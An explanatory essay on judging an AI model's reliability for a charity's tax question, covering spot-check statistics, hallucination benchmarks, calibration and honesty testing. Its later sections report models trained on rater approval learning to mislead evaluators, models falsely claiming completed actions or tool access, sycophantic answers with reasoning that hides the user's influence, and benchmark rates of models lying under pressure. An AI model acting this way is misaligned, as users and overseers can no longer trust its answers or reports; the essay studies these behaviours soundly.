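### What a run of clean checks proves

The treasurer can find out directly whether the model reaches the 98% she needs by doing a spot check. She independently checks a random sample of the model's claims and uses the results to estimate the error rate among the rest.

If the model were wrong 2% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 149 random checks would be 0.98 multiplied by itself 149 times, or just under 5%. So 149 clean checks are good evidence that the error rate is below 2%. More generally, after *n* clean checks, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at

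1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. They call the approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new operations. A surgeon with 100 perfect operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

| Loss if wrong | Cost of a check | Accuracy at which skipping pays | Clean checks needed | Cost of those checks |
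|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £5 | 90% | 29 | £145 |
| £10,000 | £200 | 98% | 149 | £29,800 |
| £1,000,000 | £200 | 99.98% | about 15,000 | about £3 million |

These numbers assume that the sample contains no errors. If the treasurer finds one error, she needs about 240 checks to support the same claim. She also has to count every check, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually get 149 in a row right if she keeps checking.

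The bound is stricter than she needs, because her average loss depends on the error rate she should expect, not on the highest rate the evidence leaves open. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decisions should use the expected rate. To calculate it, she has to state what she believed before she began checking. If she thought every error rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, her expected rate after *n* clean checks is 1/(*n* + 2), which drops below 2% after 49 checks. But that assumption implies a 50% chance that the model is wrong more than half the time, which is absurd for a current model. If she instead began by expecting a 5% error rate, about as firmly as if she had seen one mistake in twenty claims, 31 clean checks would be enough.

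Winkler and colleagues show that using the cautious rule-of-three bound as a test's error rate can understate the chance that a patient is ill. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the bound as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the expected rate gave 5.3%.

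31 or 49 clean checks might satisfy a treasurer deciding for her own charity. An organisation that tells thousands of charities to stop checking has more reason to insist on 149, because those charities may not share its starting beliefs, and they will all lose money at once if it is wrong.

### Clean samples from a faulty model

All of these calculations assume that each checked claim is drawn independently from the claims that matter, and that the checker is always right. Real samples usually don't fully meet these conditions.

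**Errors come in groups.** A model that has learned a wrong rule about an exemption will get most questions about it wrong, and one that has learned the right rule will get most of them right, so ten questions about that exemption show little more than one. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this grouping. It is 0 when answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 when all the answers in a group are right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that when ρ is 1, each group counts as a single observation. For values in between, *n* checks in groups of *m* are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

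With 150 checks in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the sample is as informative as about 40 independent checks. The upper bound rises from 2% to about 7%, far above what the treasurer can accept. A correlation of 0.1 would still raise it to nearly 4%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the reduced number in the formula is only a rough shortcut, and that a proper analysis would model the correlation directly.

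Whether 0.3 is realistic depends on the questions. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations of this kind lie between 0 and 0.2. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. That study counted names rather than mistakes, so it doesn't establish how strongly tax errors are correlated.

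Lijo had 140 clean briefs from one AI model, but they came from only 20 sets of company filings. Counting the briefs separately gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate, which is under the 4.5% below which skipping the review made sense in his set-up. He calls that count generous. If the briefs from each set were always right or wrong together, he would have only 20 observations and a bound of about 14%. The remedy is to spread the checks out. The treasurer learns far more by asking one question on each of 150 rules than by asking ten on each of 15.

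**A new question may differ from the ones used to check the model.** *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of paperwork from financial firms. The models copied fixed details out of fund documents without error, but were right 79.9% of the time when they had to work out whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions. One model scored 92.7% across all the work but 31.9% on the balances, so anyone who judged it by its overall score would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on balances.

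The treasurer therefore has to choose a reference class. If 15 of the 150 checked questions were about charity grants, she could use all 150, which gives a bound of 2%, or only those 15, which gives 18%. All 150 together provide plenty of evidence, but much of it comes from easier questions, and the 15 on grants are too few to prove much.

The treasurer should narrow the class of questions by features that affect how often the model errs. A question about a rule that changed last month doesn't belong with questions about rules that have stood for years, because the model may have learned the old version. A question that needs three facts about the contract doesn't belong with one she could answer from a single line of guidance. The charity's cause probably doesn't matter, so she can ignore it. With enough data, researchers can test these guesses by splitting the record by feature and comparing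 error rates. In Ahuja's tests, the harder tasks required doing arithmetic on a document or applying a rule to it. The treasurer's question requires applying a rule to a particular grant, so the model's success at copying details should not reassure her.

Splitting the record requires more checks, however. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the usual correction for making several such claims at once. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2% in every one of ten classes, an auditor needs 263 checks with no errors in each class, compared with 149 for a single class.

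**Random checks often miss rare faults.** A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing in 150 random checks. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that an auditor needs about 2,995 clean checks to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the fault occurs at random, the treasurer can ignore it, since it costs her £10 on average. With £1,000,000 at stake, it costs £1,000 on average, so a £200 check is well worth it. But the fault could instead affect every question about one unusual exemption and no others. Most users would then never encounter it, while a charity that depends on that exemption would get the wrong answer every time.

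**Checkers make mistakes too.** If the accountant misses one error in five, 149 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%, and the treasurer would need 186 to bring that limit back to 2%. A hurried check can miss much more. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects when a report lists none.

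Sometimes a checker is wrong on the same cases as the model. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulated groups of AI workers that voted on each case before a separate checker reviewed the verdict. In one case in ten, something misled the whole group, and each worker then had an 80% chance of being wrong. Without a checker, 11.57% of the verdicts were wrong. The paper also simulated a checker that was wrong on 2% of ordinary cases and on every case that misled the group. After it reviewed every verdict, 11.80% were wrong, slightly more than with no checker.

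An error in the answer key can distort the results of a whole test. Ahuja found that one of his keys wrongly classed a client as a large company. As a result, two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. None of his automatic safeguards detected the error, and he found it only because one result looked implausible.

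A spot check also assumes that someone can establish the right answer, and that the model doesn't answer differently when it recognises a test.

### Spending checks where they matter

Uniform sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however much depends on it, so it is good for estimating an error rate but poor at preventing losses. Suppose a large charity receives 1,000 answers from a model in a year. A mistake would cost £50 on each of 900 answers, £10,000 on each of 90 and £1,000,000 on each of the other ten. The model is right 99% of the time in each group, and the charity can afford 100 checks at £200 each.

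If the charity chooses the 100 answers to check at random, it will on average check one of the ten most important and prevent about £11,000 of expected losses. If it checks the ten most important and the 90 in the middle, it will prevent £109,000. Checking those ten costs £2,000 and prevents £100,000 of the losses. The other 90 checks cost £18,000 and prevent £9,000, so they are worth their cost only if the charity learns something from them that it can use later.

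The rule for skipping checks gives the same result for all claims with the same stakes and the same chance of error, so a charity that knew the error rate exactly would check all such claims or none. If it is still learning the rate, it has reason to check some of them. The most sensible plan is to check every claim whose expected loss exceeds the price of the check, and a random sample of the others.

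The charity can vary the sampling rate for the other answers as long as it weights each checked answer by the number of answers it represents. If it checks half of the £10,000 answers and one in twenty of the £50 answers, each error it finds counts as about two errors among the £10,000 answers and about twenty among the £50 answers. Without the weights, a sample that favours large grants would misstate the overall error rate whenever the model's error rate differs between large and small grants. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends setting a separate tolerable error rate for each critical kind of mistake, so that a low rate of harmless errors can't make up for a high rate of serious ones.

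Wang and colleagues tested stakes-based checking on software agents in a simulated environment. A policy that weighed each possible check against the action it would protect spent 33.9% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information. By the study's measure, neither policy let any harmful actions through.

Some checks should go to answers that nobody has any reason to doubt, not only to those that look doubtful. In the simulation of voting workers, sending the closest votes to a reliable checker worked better than random checks when each misled worker was wrong 80% of the time. At 90%, random checks did better, leaving 9.41% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.98% for the closest-vote method. The workers had become so likely to be wrong together that 24% of their unanimous verdicts were mistaken, and the closest-vote method left all of those unchecked.

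### Sharing the cost

For one charity, even a well-designed sample costs more than it is worth. The treasurer would spend £29,800 on 149 checks to find out whether she could save £200. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, each skipped check would save her £200 but lose her an average of £100 through errors, so she would need 298 more questions like this one to recover the cost.

A thousand charities with similar questions could share the cost of the same sample at £29.80 each, and each would save more than that the first time it relied on the result. An umbrella body, an insurer, or the model's developer under an outside auditor could organise this. The 149 questions would have to be chosen at random from those the charities really ask, and all answered by the version of the model they are using. Pooling doesn't remove the clustering problem. If 149 treasurers all send in a question about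 the same funder's standard grant, checking all the answers gives little more evidence than checking one.

A pool that waits for users to report mistakes would be cheaper, but it can't produce an error rate. Medicine has long had this problem, because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily once a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from these reports. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, regulators advise them to apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied.

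Reports about a model would be even harder to interpret. A patient often notices a rash, but a charity given a wrong tax answer may not find out until an inspector writes to it years later, and most users never check at all. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no reported burglaries. If 99% of residents replied that they had none, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% replied, it may not be. Anyone who pools checks should therefore publish how many answers were examined and how they were chosen, along with the errors found.

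## Measuring accuracy and stated confidence

Each time a major model comes out, testers check thousands of its answers and publish the results. They use benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. To use a benchmark score, the treasurer needs to know what the testers counted as a mistake and how they scored "I don't know" answers.

### What counts as a mistake

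The simplest benchmarks consist of short questions with one known answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the testing company Artificial Analysis built from 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and business. The models can't search the web, and the testers tell them to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. In one question, the model has to give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 28.0 is incorrect, and 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough. If the model replies that it can't be certain without looking the figure up, the question counts as not attempted.

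Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, partially, incorrectly and not at all. Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from them:

- accuracy = *c*
- net score = *c* − *i*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a question the model declines to answer counts as zero.

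The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The rate can also get worse when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, and declines ten. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then answers one of those ten correctly, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%, although the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

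A long answer can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so testers check each claim separately. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany built from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second AI model played the user and asked two follow-up questions each time. The researchers checked whether each source existed and whether it supported what the model said, so a claim could fail even if its source was real. Because checking claims this way doesn't penalize omissions, a short, vague answer may score better than a full one.

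Measuring accuracy per claim and per answer can give very different impressions of the same model. According to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the kind of conversation in which users had flagged factual errors. Its individual claims were correct 23% more often than those of GPT-5.4, but factual errors in its answers fell by only 3%. Longer answers could explain the difference, since a model that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong. OpenAI warned that these conversations did not represent ordinary use.

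With the third method, testers give the model documents and check its answer against them. Only departures from the documents count as mistakes, so a model that accurately repeats an outdated guide passes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes two tests of this kind. In one, an answer about a patient's medical records must be complete and must not contradict them. In the other, the model writes a legal document, which gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. That rule discourages a model from adding invented material to good work. But a document that misses a requirement also gets no credit, so a model that can't complete a required section scores no worse if it makes the section up.

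### Scores in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Any two of its three scores are enough to work out how many questions a model got right, how many it got wrong, and how many it either declined or answered partially. The first three models in this table took the original test, and the last two took the new, harder one. All figures are rounded percentages.

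| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 46 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |

The 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 figures from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and the last two rows from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

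The last column is closest to what the treasurer wants, the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new test, but about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would have meant picking the model whose answers were wrong more than three times as often.

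Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was too low for the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. It made few mistakes largely because it declined to answer so many questions. That suits a treasurer who can afford an accountant, but is less useful to someone who has nowhere else to ask.

A net score of 54 can't by itself show that a model is unreliable, because a model that answered 54% of the questions correctly and declined the rest would get the same score without giving a false answer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless cites Carbon's net score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable.

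A high score would mean little if developers had trained their models on the test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps others private, and models that had memorised the public ones should do noticeably better on them. Across 86 models, however, the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average.

These results go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) in late October, only selected users had access to Carbon. Three weeks later, the company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks and that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' general ranking.

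Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but many people now use models that search the web first. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%. These models date from around the start of 2026 and several generations have followed, so current rates are probably lower. For the treasurer, the kind of error that remained after search matters more than the overall rate. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of content that its sources didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. So with search on, a citation was more likely to lead to a real page than to one that supported the answer.

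### Why models guess

Models give wrong answers partly because right-or-wrong marking gives a guess a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Their remedy is to deduct points for mistakes. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*k* points on average. Declining earns zero, so answering is worthwhile only when *k* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*). A tester who wants answers only when the model is more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at

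*t* / (1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 90%.

The treasurer's threshold is 98%, which gives a penalty of 49 points. This matches the ratio of what she loses by relying on a wrong answer to what she saves by relying on a correct one. A correct answer saves her the £200 cost of a check. A wrong one loses her £10,000 but still saves the £200, so she ends up £9,800 worse off than if she had checked, which is 49 times the £200 saving.

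Omniscience deducts only one point for a mistake, so a model gets the best net score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The treasurer would want it to answer only when it was at least 98% sure. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, so that the same model could answer at low confidence for one user and only at high confidence for another. Omniscience instructs models to answer only when confident, but its instructions don't include a threshold.

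Benchmarks have changed somewhat since Kalai and colleagues made their proposal in September 2025. Omniscience, which appeared two months later and cites their argument, now makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's general ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. That 5% directly rewards models for not giving a wrong answer when they don't know. The rest of the ranking still consists largely of tests that give credit only for success, including a 1,000-question exam that counts for 10%.

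It is harder to establish from outside whether developers have changed their training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) then found that GPT-6 Astra had lowered the rate to 51% while answering 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly. One would expect this result if OpenAI had stopped rewarding guesses, because a model that only declined to answer more often would usually lose some correct answers too. However, other changes to the model could have had the same effect, and Astra still gave a wrong answer about half the time when it didn't give the right one.

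Adding web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Checking what "90% sure" means

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. This helps only if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, which is what calibration means. To measure it, testers ask a model to attach a probability to each claim, group the claims by that probability, and check how many in each group are true. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

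| Stated confidence | Claims checked | True | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 95 | −4 |
| 90% | 100 | 82 | −8 |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | −5 |
| 50% | 100 | 51 | +1 |

Of the 100 claims the model made with 90% confidence, only 82 were true. If the model were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, a result this bad would occur in only about one in a hundred such tests. The treasurer should therefore treat "90% sure" from this model as meaning about 82%. A steady gap does little harm once she knows about it, because she can correct for it, as with Iizuka's fast clock. But claims made with 99% confidence, in the top row, are true only 95% of the time. She needs 98%, so no level of stated confidence would justify skipping the accountant.

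A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on one subject. Suppose it makes 100 claims with 90% confidence, half about geography and half about tax. If 49 of the geography claims and 41 of the tax claims are true, the model seems perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right on only 82% of the tax claims. As with accuracy, a user needs figures for the right reference class, such as tax claims if the question is about tax.

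A well-calibrated model may not help a user decide which claims to check. Imagine two models that each make 200 claims, of which 164 are true. The first assigns 82% confidence to every claim. The second assigns 99% confidence to 100 claims, of which 99 are true, and 65% to the other 100, of which 65 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. Suppose that relying on a false claim loses the user £10,000, and that an accountant who catches every error charges £200 per claim. A user of the first model should check all 200 claims, for £40,000. A user of the second should check only the 100 doubtful claims, for £20,000, and accept one expected loss of £10,000 among the others, for a total of £30,000. The second model saves money because its confidence levels separate the claims that are likely to be true from the rest.

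Some evidence suggests that real models can do this. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's answers about its own certainty and the activity inside its network both helped predict whether it was right. But the treasurer needs the claims in the top group to be true more than 98% of the time, and confirming that would take about as many checks as confirming the accuracy of a model that gave no probabilities.

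Kalai and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require the model to report its confidence as a number. Testers ask the model the same questions several times, each time stating a different confidence threshold and the matching penalty for mistakes. They then check whether it declines more questions and makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises. The researchers call this property behavioral calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. The treasurer could add "answer only if you are more than 98% sure" to her question, but without such a test she wouldn't know whether the model could follow the instruction.

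The Omniscience results give a rough idea of how much models differ here. Every model was told to answer only if confident. GPT-5 answered anyway and was wrong more often than it was right, while Carbon was wrong in 7% of its answers. Carbon's willingness to answer a question is therefore fairly good evidence that it knows the answer, while GPT-5's willingness showed very little about whether it knew.

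### What the reader hears

Most answers come without a probability, so the reader has to infer one from the wording. A model could write "The grant is not taxable" whether its confidence is 75% or 99%. A treasurer who reads that sentence will probably take it as close to certain, because an accountant who had doubts would usually mention them.

Words such as "probably" are less helpful than they seem, because readers can misjudge how much confidence they express. If a model uses the word for claims that turn out true 70% of the time, and the treasurer takes it to mean 90%, she will expect one in ten such claims to be wrong, when three are. Better calibration wouldn't fix this, because she would still misread the word. Tax language can be ambiguous in another way, since "Grants like this are generally exempt" could express low confidence, or high confidence in a rule that has exceptions. In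 the first case she needs a second opinion on the law, and in the second she needs to find out whether an exception applies to her charity.

Stating confidence as a number for each important claim would avoid both problems, but Kalai and colleagues observe that this can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". They mention other ways to signal uncertainty, such as hedging, asking a question and leaving out doubtful details. For example, someone who knows only the season of a birthday can truthfully say "sometime in autumn". But current scoring gives models little reason to answer this way. On Omniscience, the truthful but imprecise answer of 25 for the heating value scores no higher than giving no answer.

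### Forty claims in one report

A reply of several pages is less likely to be entirely correct than any single claim in it. If a report contains 40 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.99^40, or about 67%. About one such report in three contains at least one false claim.

| Chance that each claim is true | Chance that all 40 are true | Average number of false claims |
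|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 4 |

To be 98% sure that the whole report is right, a reader would need each claim to be 99.95% reliable, or wrong about once in 2,000 times.

Real mistakes often come in groups, so the same number of errors affects fewer reports and leaves more of them error-free. With each claim still 99% likely to be true, the share of error-free reports could range from 60%, if no report contained more than one error, to 99%, if every faulty report were wrong throughout. A claim-by-claim score can't distinguish these cases, so testers who want to know how often a whole report is correct have to grade whole reports.

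Some benchmarks pass an answer only if it meets every requirement of the task. Artificial Analysis runs one called GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with an average of about 13 requirements per task. Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% of the time, in line with the best results so far. If every task had 13 unrelated requirements of equal difficulty, a model that met each one about 92% of the time would get roughly the same score. A model that does well on each requirement can therefore still have a fault in two-thirds of its answers. Some of the requirements may concern what an answer leaves out, so the score doesn't measure only false statements.

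A wrong date in a report's background section may not affect the treasurer's tax at all, so she should pick out the claims on which the conclusion depends, for instance that the payment counts as a grant in law, that an exemption covers it and that the exemption is still in force. If each of these claims is 99% likely to be true and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 97% chance that all three are true. If a single false claim would make the tax due, her expected loss without a check is about £300, so the £200 check is worth buying even though every claim passed her 98% threshold.

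### What the scores tell the treasurer

The benchmarks give her good reason to prefer some models to others, and to check how often a model's answers are wrong before considering the extent of its knowledge. She should use the results for law where she can, because the best model overall may not be the best one for her question. Jackson and colleagues compared results across the six fields, and models from three different companies each ranked first in at least one.

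She also has to check that the version and settings tested match those of the model she uses. Many of the leading scores come from models running at their highest effort level, which is slow and expensive, and a free chatbot may run at a lower one. Jackson and colleagues classed GPT-5, when run at its minimal setting, among the models that knew a lot but were unreliable.

No published score gives her the probability that the answer about her grant is true. Only an expert should be able to answer the Omniscience questions, and the testers used leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Her question may be much easier, which would make the model less likely to get it wrong than the benchmark suggests. But the benchmark questions have short, exact answers, such as a name or a date, and include all the context the model needs. Hers asks how a rule applies to a particular contract, and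 she may not know which details to include. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing context, such as an answer about mobile phones to someone who meant landlines. A high Omniscience score therefore doesn't show that a model would ask her whether the funder gets anything in return for its money.

Serious and trivial mistakes also count equally in the scores, so a model loses as many points for a wrong date as for a wrong answer about tax. The scores don't show whether a model that gave a false answer lacked the fact or had reason to know better.

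If she had access to Carbon and took its 7% error rate on the benchmark as the chance of a wrong answer, relying on it would cost her about £700 on average, so she should pay the accountant. To justify skipping him, she would need evidence that the model makes mistakes on questions like hers less than a third as often as on the benchmark.

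## Testing whether a model says what it believes

A model that wrongly tells the treasurer her grant is tax-free may have learned the wrong rule. It may instead have learned the right rule but given her a different answer, because raters rewarded welcome answers during its training or because the company running the chatbot told it to sound reassuring. She loses £10,000 either way, but the two faults need different tests. Questions with known answers will expose a wrong rule. A model that departs from its own evidence only under certain conditions can still answer them all correctly if those conditions don't arise during the test.

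*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates error from lying by comparing the truth, the model's belief and its statement. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false. It lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends someone to accept the statement as true. An inaccurate model can therefore be honest, like an adviser who sincerely cites an exemption that no longer exists. A model with a false belief can also lie and happen to say something true.

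Honesty requires more than not lying. If a model has no settled view on whether a grant is taxable and still writes "The grant is not taxable", it isn't contradicting a belief, but its internal evidence doesn't support such an unqualified statement.

### What counts as a belief

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever it answers when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree. They leave open whether a language model really has beliefs to contradict, which Pritchard would deny. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked directly, and will also direct a traveller to Paris if they ask the way to the capital. If the treasurer's model treats grants like hers as taxable in its answers to five plainly worded questions and in a worked example, then by this definition it believes they are taxable.

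The alternative is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes huge numbers of intermediate values, called activations, and some of them carry information that shapes its later answers. On this view, a model believes what its activations encode, even if it writes something else.

The behavioural and internal definitions of honesty can lead to different conclusions about a model that gives the same false answer every time. The model is honest but mistaken by the behavioural definition. It would be dishonest by the internal definition if its activations encoded the truth, though researchers would first have to show that those activations represent what the model takes to be true and not, say, what most people think. The behavioural definition is usually enough for the treasurer, because an ordinary accuracy test will catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time. The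 internal definition matters more for questions whose answers nobody can check.

### How dishonesty limits reliability

Let *h* be the probability that the model is honest about a claim, *a* the probability that the claim is true if the model is honest, and *b* the probability that it is true if the model isn't. The claim is then true with probability

*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*.

If *h* is 97%, *a* is 99% and *b* is 50%, the result is 97.5%, below the 98% the treasurer needs. Relying on the answer would cost her about £247 on average, so she should pay for the £200 check, even though the model's knowledge of tax looked good enough for her to skip it.

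Better knowledge can't always compensate for a lower *h*. If *h* were 95%, a model that knew every tax rule would still be right only 97.5% of the time.

The value of *b* depends on the kind of dishonesty. A model that bluffs on a yes-or-no question with no idea of the answer will be right about half the time. A model that lies, stating the opposite of what it believes, will be right only when its belief is wrong, which happens 1% of the time if *a* is 99%. If the model is honest 97% of the time and lies the rest, its overall reliability falls to 96.1%. To reach 98%, the treasurer would need a model that is honest about 98% of the time if it bluffs the rest of the time, or about 99% if it lies.

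She wouldn't need to know *h* if she could spot-check enough of the model's answers in ordinary use, because those results would already reflect any dishonesty. But most published figures come from tests. A model that is honest throughout a test and 97% honest afterwards would score 99% on the test and then be right 97.5% of the time for her.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Raters often reward an answer for sounding right, so training on their ratings can make a model more persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on such an imperfect reward learned to exploit their evaluators' weaknesses and convince them even when the answer was wrong.

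To find out whether the reward caused the problem, the researchers also trained models with a perfect one. They rewarded the question-answering model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but people's approval of their answers rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its evaluators often said they were unsure whether it was right. Training for correctness may therefore produce a model that people trust too little, whereas training for approval can produce one that is more convincing than it is accurate. Training for correctness also requires someone to know the right answer. When nobody does, developers have to rely mainly on approval.

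This can all happen without a model believing one thing and saying another. Training may have favored the kinds of answer that tired or hurried raters let through. But the treasurer judges an answer much as those raters did, by reading it, so she can be misled in the same way.

Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to carry out long tasks with software tools. In this training, a model can be rewarded for work it didn't do if it reports the work convincingly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of the company's new model, classes false claims about completed actions, tool access and verification as deception. OpenAI treats them as a plausible sign that a model puts finishing its task ahead of other considerations. In the treasurer's case, a model might say it has just consulted the official guidance when its search had failed. She might give that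 sentence more weight than anything in the answer about tax.

### Answers that follow the user's hopes

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy. Testers can detect it by asking a question neutrally, asking it again with the user's opinion added, and counting how many answers change. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI tested whether a patient's opinion influenced GPT-6 Astra's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted the overall pattern of answers, but the model's written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. Even so, the treasurer can't count on an explanation to reveal that her own hopes influenced the answer.

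Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging or moralising. A model that habitually disagrees would be no more informative than one that habitually agrees, so a test should count changes toward disagreement as well as toward agreement.

Sycophancy makes a model's welcome answers less reliable and its unwelcome answers more reliable. Suppose a model answers a neutrally worded question correctly 95% of the time. If the treasurer mentions that she hopes the grant is tax-free, the model says "not taxable" in 99% of the cases where that is true, but also in 20% of the cases where the grant is taxable. If the grant was equally likely to be taxable or not, "not taxable" is now wrong about 17% of the time, up from 5%, and "taxable" is wrong only about 1% of the time. These figures are invented,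 but reliability shifts in the same directions for any model that leans towards the answer its user wants. She should ask in a new conversation without revealing which answer she wants. If she has already revealed it and the model still gives the other answer, she has good reason to take that answer seriously.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure lying on a large scale. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that the researchers could verify, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

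1. The model receives a request that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same fact, three times in all. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions check whether the model's belief is consistent.
3. A second model works out which version of the fact each answer asserts, and a program compares them. If the statement contradicts the belief, the test records a lie.

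*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some examples are requests to invent statistics or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others privately give the model a fact but encourage it to tell the user something else. Still others test whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has just told.

Ren and colleagues list ten models from early 2025, which lied in anywhere from 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models), but they tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that the better honesty scores probably came from choices about design and later training.

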